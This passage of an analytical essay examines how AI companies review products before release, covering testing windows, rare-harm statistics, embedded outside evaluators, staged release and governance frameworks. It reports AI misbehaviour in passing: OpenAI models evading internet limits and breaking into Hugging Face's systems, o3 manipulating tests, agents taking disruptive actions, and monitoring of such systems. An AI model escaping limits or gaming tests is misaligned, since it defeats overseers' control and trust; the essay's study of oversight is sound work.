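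Sherman's system would suit a rule such as deleting data within a set period. It would work less well for check-ins, where the main question is whether any rule covers loneliness. If none does, the software has to detect the gap from the answers of a team that may not have thought of loneliness either.

Meta has since continued with the plan. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Meta said that technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). People would still review high-risk and novel products, and would audit the AI's low-risk reviews afterwards.

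By March 2026, AI was doing the first pass in most cases. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, described the aim as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". He said the system fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. That would be a real improvement on a form in week seven. He also said it finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but he gave no error rate.

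Meta has published a comparison of AI and human error for a different process, deciding which posts to remove. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's figure that its newer AI systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when acting on posts that break its rules. Employees complained that AI moderation misses nuance, especially outside English. A post is much easier to judge than a product that nobody has used yet, so we can't learn much about risk review from either claim.

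In June 2026, hackers got into prominent Instagram accounts through Meta's new AI support bot. Gergely writes in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* that anyone could take over an account by asking the bot to change the account's email address. A competent review should have caught this. But it isn't publicly known whether the bot went through automated review, human review or neither, so the case is weak evidence against automating review.

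### AI-written code and the load on reviewers

AI coding tools could overwhelm reviewers if launches grew as fast as code, but at Meta launches have grown more slowly. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found that AI agents were falling short of the productivity gains the company had hoped for. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) cites internal figures showing that, by June 2026, changes to the code of internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 per cent in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36 per cent.

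The smaller figure is closer to what a psychologist or lawyer would have to review. Applied to the first row of the table, it would raise requests from 4 a week to 5.4. The reviewers can handle only 5 a week, so the queue would grow by about 23 cases a year. To keep the average time at one week, they would need to work about 29 per cent faster.

AI has probably helped them do some of that. Protti says that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start, and software can take over much of this. Meta's *Privacy progress* gives an average of 1,200 reviews a month in the version that covers 2023, then 1,400, and 1,800 in the latest version. However, Meta extended the process from privacy to other risks during this period, and its totals, like Microsoft's, may mix quick decisions with long reviews, so these totals don't show whether Meta can handle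 more hard cases than before. AI doesn't shorten a three-month study of lonely users, and it can't settle a disagreement with a product manager.

Faster coding may also create work after launch. Major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40 per cent in a year, and the time staff spent on them rose 70 per cent. An internal post in April blamed unchecked AI agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta also laid off about 8,000 people and moved 7,000 others in May, so AI-written code may not explain the whole increase. Some of these incidents should reopen a review, but the register of planned launches will not include them.

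Changes in team size could matter as much as the amount of code. By June, at least 11 units at Meta had replaced product teams of 10 to 20 people with "pods" of three to five. A hundred people who once formed five to ten teams would now form 20 to 33. Each pod can plan its own launches, and few will have a member to spare as a part-time safety champion.

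## Getting sound findings before the launch date

Reviewers still need time to study a launch after it reaches the front of the queue. Extra staff can read more test conversations in a week, but finding out how a month of check-ins affects someone takes at least a month.

The times below are rough estimates for a company that has done such work before.

| Evidence | Question about check-ins | Preparation | Collecting and reading the results |
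|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Does the chatbot reply safely when users mention suicide? | A week or two for a new test, almost none for an old one | Hours to two days |
| Expert red teaming | Can a persistent user get it to encourage self-harm? | One week | One to three weeks |
| Interviews with affected groups | Who else reads a user's phone, and what would they do? | Two to four weeks | Two to three weeks |
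| Controlled study of users | Do users become lonelier? | Three to six weeks | Five weeks to four months |

Automated tests are fast because software can simulate the user and grade the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, lists mental health benchmarks in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. Automated tests find only the kinds of failure their designers thought to look for. Red teamers can follow a hunch, but they need a few days to learn how the product works.

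Finding people to interview causes most of the delay in interview research. Most of the technology workers whom Ali and colleagues contacted did not give an interview, and a gay man in a country that criminalises homosexuality has stronger reasons to decline. A local charity might arrange five conversations in a fortnight. That is enough to learn that some families share phones, but not to estimate how many do.

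Reviewers can sometimes save time by checking the company's own study instead of running another. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, when it wanted to know how dangerous someone could make them with further training. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and their advice changed the final tests. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. Similarly, if the psychologist saw the design of the planned check-ins A/B test before week five, she could add two questions about loneliness to it.

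### A four-week trial of chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the one the psychologist wants. Seven of the researchers were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The final sample was 981 people.

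The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group paired one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (any subject, a daily personal prompt or a daily impersonal prompt). The personal prompts, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life," were the most like check-ins.

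On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than people who talked about whatever they liked, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

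The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. However, participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might have talked to the chatbot more because of it, so the trial can't show that the extra use caused the harm. Average use was also only 5.3 minutes a day, much less than a devoted user would spend.

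The study's 28 days of exposure alone fill two ordinary sprints. Designing the study, getting approval from an ethics board, recruiting a thousand people and analysing more than 300,000 messages take additional time. Cutting the exposure to a week would be risky because participants showed little emotional dependence on average after one week. A team that stopped there could easily have felt reassured. The paper came out in March 2025, ten months after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

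The check-ins team could still finish a smaller trial before the launch if it started before the feature existed. In weeks one and two, the psychologist would recruit 300 adult volunteers. In weeks three to six, half of them would get a morning message, which a researcher could write by hand, and the other half would get nothing. She would have results in week seven. The trial would test the idea rather than the finished feature, and 300 people are too few to detect a small effect, but it would have the comparison group that the larger trial lacked.

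### How many conversations a rare harm takes to find

Some harms are quick but rare. Suppose that in one conversation out of 10,000, the chatbot tells a distressed user that nobody would miss them. The chance that testers see this at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Dividing three by the rate gives this estimate.

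If the company hires fifty testers and each holds 40 conversations a day, about one every twelve minutes, they get through 2,000 a day.

| Working days | Conversations | Chance of seeing the harm at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 86% |
| 15 | 30,000 | 95% |

A two-week sprint has ten working days, so even fifty full-time testers would need a third week. A product manager might also dismiss a single sighting as a fluke. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm three times, the testers would need about 63,000 conversations, which would take nearly 32 working days.

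A clean test result proves little about a widely used product. If testers find no harmful conversations in a sample of 10,000, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that would be 300 harmful ones.

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, that testers talk like real users and that they recognise the harm when they see it. Expert red teamers deliberately break the second assumption by steering conversations towards dangerous subjects. They may find the failure in an afternoon this way, but they won't know how often ordinary users would encounter it.

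Simulated users can produce 30,000 conversations overnight, so the work shifts to judging them. Those conversations should contain about three real failures. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations, someone also has to read 300 false alarms, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. If the grader misses half the real failures, the company needs 60,000 conversations for the same chance of catching one. Even a large number of short conversations will not reveal a habit that takes three months to form.

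### Reported testing windows

Testers had six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* cited eight people who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, including o3, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," a tester said, as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

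OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

This reply is partly right. The three figures also measure different things, since GPT-4's six months included work on mitigations, while GPT-4o's week covered a single set of tests. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed. A GPT-4 tester told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a tester with a few days would have had to find them much faster or miss them.

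Short tests tend to make a model look less capable than it is, because testers need time to learn how to get its best performance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had less time with o3 than with its predecessor o1. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected more effort would have produced higher scores. METR still noticed o3 manipulating tests in its own favour.

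Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the flagship models of 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Launch dates give only a rough idea of the pace. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to general release in thirteen days, but outsiders may have had access for weeks before the preview. A company can also extend the time before release. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in late November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and said it might wait longer.

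### Testing the version that ships

Testers can also spend their few days on a version that nobody will use, because developers often give outsiders a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model still in training. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for this in the *Financial Times* report, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

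A company can check with little effort whether the launch version is "nearly identical" to the one the red teamers tested by running the same automated tests on both. If the scores match, the red teamers' findings probably still apply. If the scores differ, the red teamers should repeat at least part of their work, and the company should leave time for that before launch.

Product teams face the same problem on a smaller scale. An engineer who rewrites one sentence of the chatbot's instructions in week seven could change its replies as much as a new model would. Similarly, an evaluator who tests only an agent's model may miss the effect of the software around it, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model host Hugging Face, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Reviewers of check-ins should therefore record which model, instructions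 and filters were in use when they found each problem.

Waiting to test the final version solves this but leaves no time to act on the results, and it misses whatever happens earlier. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A test just before release could not have caught that, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

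### Outside evaluators who stay

One way to get sound findings before a launch is to stop tying outside tests to launch dates. METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not a release was coming, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Since then, evaluators have begun to work inside the developers' offices. The companies call them "embedded", but unlike embedded reviewers on a product team, they work for another organisation. The early visits were short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one METR employee who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group,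 Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators continuous access, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. An evaluator who already has access when a new model arrives doesn't have to spend the first week arranging a contract and a login. She can also check whether the company fixed the problems she found the previous quarter.

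Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

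That power mattered in METR's first report under this arrangement, which asked how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It is useful that METR was allowed to disclose this, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust.

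OpenAI named four evaluators in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ a good deal:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
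- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The publication terms limit what evaluators can report and when. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's announcement that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company, and that OpenAI can ask for redactions. The board's Safety and Security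 Committee will get the full version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for a security hole, but a long enough wait could delay publication of a finding until after the launch it concerned.

These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. Sample contracts OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, whereas Transluce now has editorial control of its report.

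Critics say the access still falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September, which was also "employee-like". Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to what he promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots," she said. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

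### Whether social scientists have similar access

No social-science organisation appears to have comparable access at either company. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's four evaluators are all studying the behaviour or training of models. Transluce is the closest to a social-science organisation because it also researches child safety, but at OpenAI it is working on tests for things like deception and manipulation.

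Charnock and colleagues also recommend a technical agenda of agent monitoring, security controls and alignment. They want it to expand later to areas such as the protection of model files and compliance with any agreement to slow development. This focus is understandable, because the companies made their promises after models had hacked into other companies' systems, and there has been no comparable shock over loneliness.

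OpenAI consults a network of physicians and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it describes as advisory groups. Advisers mostly answer the questions a company thinks to ask, whereas an evaluator who works inside the company and has access to its systems can look for questions it missed. The MIT researchers worked more closely with OpenAI than most advisers do, but only for one study.

A sociologist with METR's kind of access could read complaints about check-ins, see the A/B test results and follow what happened to the heaviest users. Her best evidence would be users' private conversations, which would raise a privacy problem that METR largely avoids. She could work on the company's computers and take away only totals. But figures on how often users return are commercially sensitive, so the company might well redact them under Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms.

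### Staged release

METR says that testing a model's capabilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". Some harms appear only in real use, because users keep talking for months and have histories that no tester would invent. This is the main argument for staged release, in which a company releases a product to small groups first and widens access as it gathers evidence.

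There are also many more real users than testers. Suppose the chatbot has a million users and the company offers check-ins to 1 per cent of them. If each of those 10,000 people replies every morning, they will have 30,000 conversations in three days. The fifty testers would need three weeks to have that many.

The drawback is that users are harmed first. If in one conversation out of 10,000 the chatbot tells a distressed user that nobody would miss them, the company should expect this to happen about three times in those 30,000 conversations. The company may not find out, because someone who deletes the app in despair looks the same in the A/B test as someone who got bored.

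Those users will probably not know they are in an experiment. The people in the MIT trial had agreed to take part, and an ethics board had approved the plan. The check-ins team could send similar messages to ten times as many people in week five without asking anyone, because companies treat an A/B test as ordinary product work.

A release stage also has to last long enough, and include the right people, to reveal the harm in question. The first stage of GPT-6 Astra's release was due to last only days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days of use by selected organisations may expose a security flaw but would reveal almost nothing about how the model affects lonely people. Some harms can surface quickly once a change reaches everyone. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update within days. Dependence is likely to take longer to appear.

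For check-ins, the company could test the feature with paid adult volunteers for two weeks, then offer it to 1 per cent of adult users in one country. Someone would read complaints every day, and the company would expand to 10 per cent only after 30,000 conversations without a launch-blocking failure. It should not use real users to find out whether a message on a locked screen can expose someone's sexuality. The first person exposed could lose their family or their freedom, and switching the feature off afterwards would not help them.

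The company could also withhold check-ins from a random 1 per cent of users for three months after the launch, and survey them alongside a similar number who have the feature. The psychologist would get her three-month study without delaying the marketing department's Thursday launch. But if she found that check-ins made people lonelier, most users would already have had them for three months, and the company would have to remove a feature that the loneliest users had come to expect every morning.

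## Who decides on a release and on what evidence

If the psychologist's three-month study finds that check-ins make people lonelier, someone other than her will probably decide whether that is reason enough to remove the feature. Large developers have published fairly detailed rules on who makes such decisions about catastrophic risks, but much less on who makes them about anything else.

### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

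Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a finding about a new model's dangerous capabilities takes this route:

1. Staff run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group gets the scores in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.
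3. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

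OpenAI's advisory group has no veto. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can make a decision without the group, which may not "filibuster". The group is also supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This helps reviewers get product managers to listen, but sometimes the right recommendation is disruptive.

The board is more independent. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body. However, the framework does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand. If its members first hear of a problem after a launch, the board can at most withdraw a model that people already have.

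Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This lets a reviewer find out what happened to her finding, which many ethics workers in the earlier interviews did not know.

The psychologist's finding about check-ins would not reach the advisory group, because no test in the first step checks for loneliness.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

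Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies, lists escalation to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in high-risk cases. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of the company's directors.

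Under Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, when a model reaches an "alert threshold", the company draws up a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The policy's examples of these bodies include the two safety councils that Google's 2026 report no longer lists, so the Launch Review forum may now do this work. Requiring a committee's approval is a stronger check than asking for its advice, provided that staff know which committee must approve the plan.

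Outsiders can more easily assign responsibility at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the policies name the people who decide. But a chief executive is also responsible for revenue, and all three companies make the decision internally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that such policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. The company itself judges whether it has met those conditions.

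### Which harms have thresholds

OpenAI tracks a risk under its framework only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the harm to happen, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be something people could not have done in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

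Loneliness from check-ins would fail at least the last of these criteria, since it builds up over months and people can recover from it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. The company said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would address the rest through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

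The table compares OpenAI's published rules for different harms.

| Harm | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: helps someone with basic training make a known threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one with laboratory equipment and no human help | High: safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
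| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | The same, with extra safeguards at High for large-scale internal use |
| Persuasion and manipulation | None | Usage rules, and monitoring after release |
| Emotional dependence | None | Tests and research, but no score that stops a release |
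| Bias | None | Research and other safety work |

Google DeepMind went further on persuasion in September 2025 by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. A chatbot that makes its users slightly lonelier would fall well below this threshold.

There is a reasonable case for keeping these frameworks narrow. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. If a hundred kinds of finding could stop a flagship model, the company would soon be under pressure to weaken the rules for all of them. But that is not a reason to leave other harms without thresholds. A company could write separate, less drastic rules for them, such as restricting a feature to adults until it has better evidence.

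The person who finds one of these other harms can rarely block a release over it. The chief executive can at any of these companies, and a lawyer usually can in practice if the harm is also illegal. In May 2025, after withdrawing its overly flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. This is the most useful public commitment for a psychologist at OpenAI, but the company did not give her a veto or specify how much qualitative evidence is enough.

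### Numbers against judgement

Test scores have several advantages over expert opinion in release decisions. At OpenAI, automated tests come first, and their thresholds are set in advance. If a model stays below those thresholds, the advisory group may recommend no further action, and then nobody has to consult an expert. OpenAI adopted this order partly because it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up.

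An expert's opinion is also easier to evade than a test score. A product manager who dislikes a psychologist's view can ask a second psychologist, who may disagree, but running the same test again will give much the same score. Scores are easier to compare between models too, since few people remember how worried a psychologist was about the previous model.

OpenAI describes the tests as approximations, and its final judgement is meant to reflect all the evidence, not just the scores. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution, because it could not rule this out.

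Product teams tend to treat uncertainty about loneliness the other way round. Take the small trial of check-ins, with 150 people in each group. Suppose those who got messages end up lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 0.23

The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of 0.13 to an increase of 0.33. Suppose also that the company would consider an increase of 0.2 serious.

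| Rule written before the trial | Result of the trial | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the launch if the trial shows that check-ins increase loneliness | It does not, because the range includes zero | Ship |
| Launch only if the trial rules out a serious increase | It does not, because the range includes 0.2 | Delay or restrict |

The two rules lead to opposite decisions from the same data. If nobody writes down a rule beforehand, the product manager can choose the first one after seeing the result, and the decision will still look scientific. The second rule is more cautious but requires many volunteers. Even if check-ins had no effect on loneliness, the company would need nearly 800 for an 80 per cent chance of passing. That figure doesn't account for people who drop out, though adjusting for starting scores could reduce the number needed.

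A company can also write criteria for qualitative judgement. For example, three outside psychologists could separately read the same 40 conversations and say whether they would advise a lonely patient to turn the feature off. If two say yes, the launch stops. The product manager can no longer dismiss the judgement as one person's opinion or seek out a fourth psychologist, though the rule doesn't make the judgement more accurate.

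The people who write release criteria may set them too low, and nobody can write one for a harm they have not imagined. The company should therefore let reviewers raise unforeseen problems in writing and require whoever signs the release decision to answer in writing before the launch. Even a short answer, such as "we accept this risk because few users are affected", would at least show who accepted the risk and why.

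### OpenAI's additions in 2026

OpenAI changed its decision process three times in 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework in May was mainly a response to new laws. Before releasing a covered model, the company now documents why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. Documenting what could invalidate the reasoning would help with any feature. For check-ins, the company might write that the approval no longer holds if it stores more than one line per conversation.

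OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves some duplicate work, because the new model will have its own report. But people may keep using the old model for a long time, and a company that releases models every few weeks could use the exemption often.

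Guidelines on safety cases followed in September. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the idea comes from safety-critical industries. A safety case has an advantage over a set of test scores because the developer has to show how the evidence supports a conclusion, and critics can then challenge that reasoning. For instance, real users must write like the simulated ones for a high score on 500 test conversations about suicide to support the claim that check-ins are safe.

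OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines apply to training by reinforcement learning, which comes well before a release. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
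- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run.
- The senior person in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

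The veto is much stronger than the advisory group's right to recommend, and the link to performance reviews addresses a recurring complaint in the interviews with ethics workers. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and they cover the behaviour and containment of models in training. The named reviewers include no lawyer or social scientist.

The dissent report would be the easiest part to copy. A colleague from another product team could spend two days writing the best case against check-ins, and the product manager would have to answer it before the Thursday launch. The decision might not change, but someone would have permission to object to it.

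OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, models train without internet access, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

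Reviewing models before staff use them addresses a real risk, because OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems before any public release. Check-ins would need a similar review before employees try the feature on their own conversations. For the public stage, OpenAI says it aims to protect against misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Check-ins could make people lonelier without either problem, even if the feature works as designed and users follow every rule.

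### How firm the rules are

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened. It would also have to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

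The last condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, but it may only slow one down. Suppose we could score safeguards out of ten, and OpenAI scores nine when a rival releases a similar model with a score of five. OpenAI could drop to six. If a second company has the same clause and another rival then releases a model with a score of three, both OpenAI and the second company could drop to four. Each would still have stronger safeguards than the least careful rival. The condition about overall risk might stop this, but the company that wants to release the model also assesses that risk.

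Under the framework, OpenAI is also supposed to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, critics argued that the models involved had already reached that level. "I think a plain reading of it would say yes," said Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

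Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August as Astra approached the Critical threshold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company said its original framework, written largely in December 2023, no longer suited models that can hack on their own. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

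One could say that OpenAI wrote the rules to fit a model it already had, although its 2025 framework had said that the company expected to update it before any model reached Critical. The threshold does seem to have changed what the company did, since Constantin reports that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing needs, and OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays". But within a few weeks, OpenAI itself decided when the model had crossed the threshold, what safeguards that required and whether it had them.

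Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to hold back even if rivals did not. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) describes the change as a downgrade under competitive pressure.

Anthropic's explanation also involved competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone while others pressed ahead. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular risk reports. According to *TIME*, it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

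Kaplan makes a serious argument that if a careful company stops, less careful ones may build the same thing a few months later. Withdrawing a promise openly is also arguably more honest than leaving one in place that nobody intends to honour. But every company in the race could make the same argument, and staff who want a delay now have to show both that the model is dangerous and that Anthropic is ahead. The policy still allows caution, as the six-week delay in November shows.

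These cases give a psychologist reason to expect less from written rules. The rules are still worth having because a company has to change them deliberately and people outside can compare the old and new versions, which nobody can do with a promise made in a meeting.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards and uses its assessments in deciding whether to release a model. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent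 danger.

Under the law, the company sets its own thresholds. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If it breaks its own published rules, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company of this size, but a reviewer can now tell an executive that ignoring the framework is illegal, and executives tend to listen to that kind of argument.

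The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Meta declined to sign. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories assess these risks before release, decide in advance what level is acceptable and send a report to the EU's AI Office. They generally also have to bring in independent outside evaluators. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act's rules on such models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

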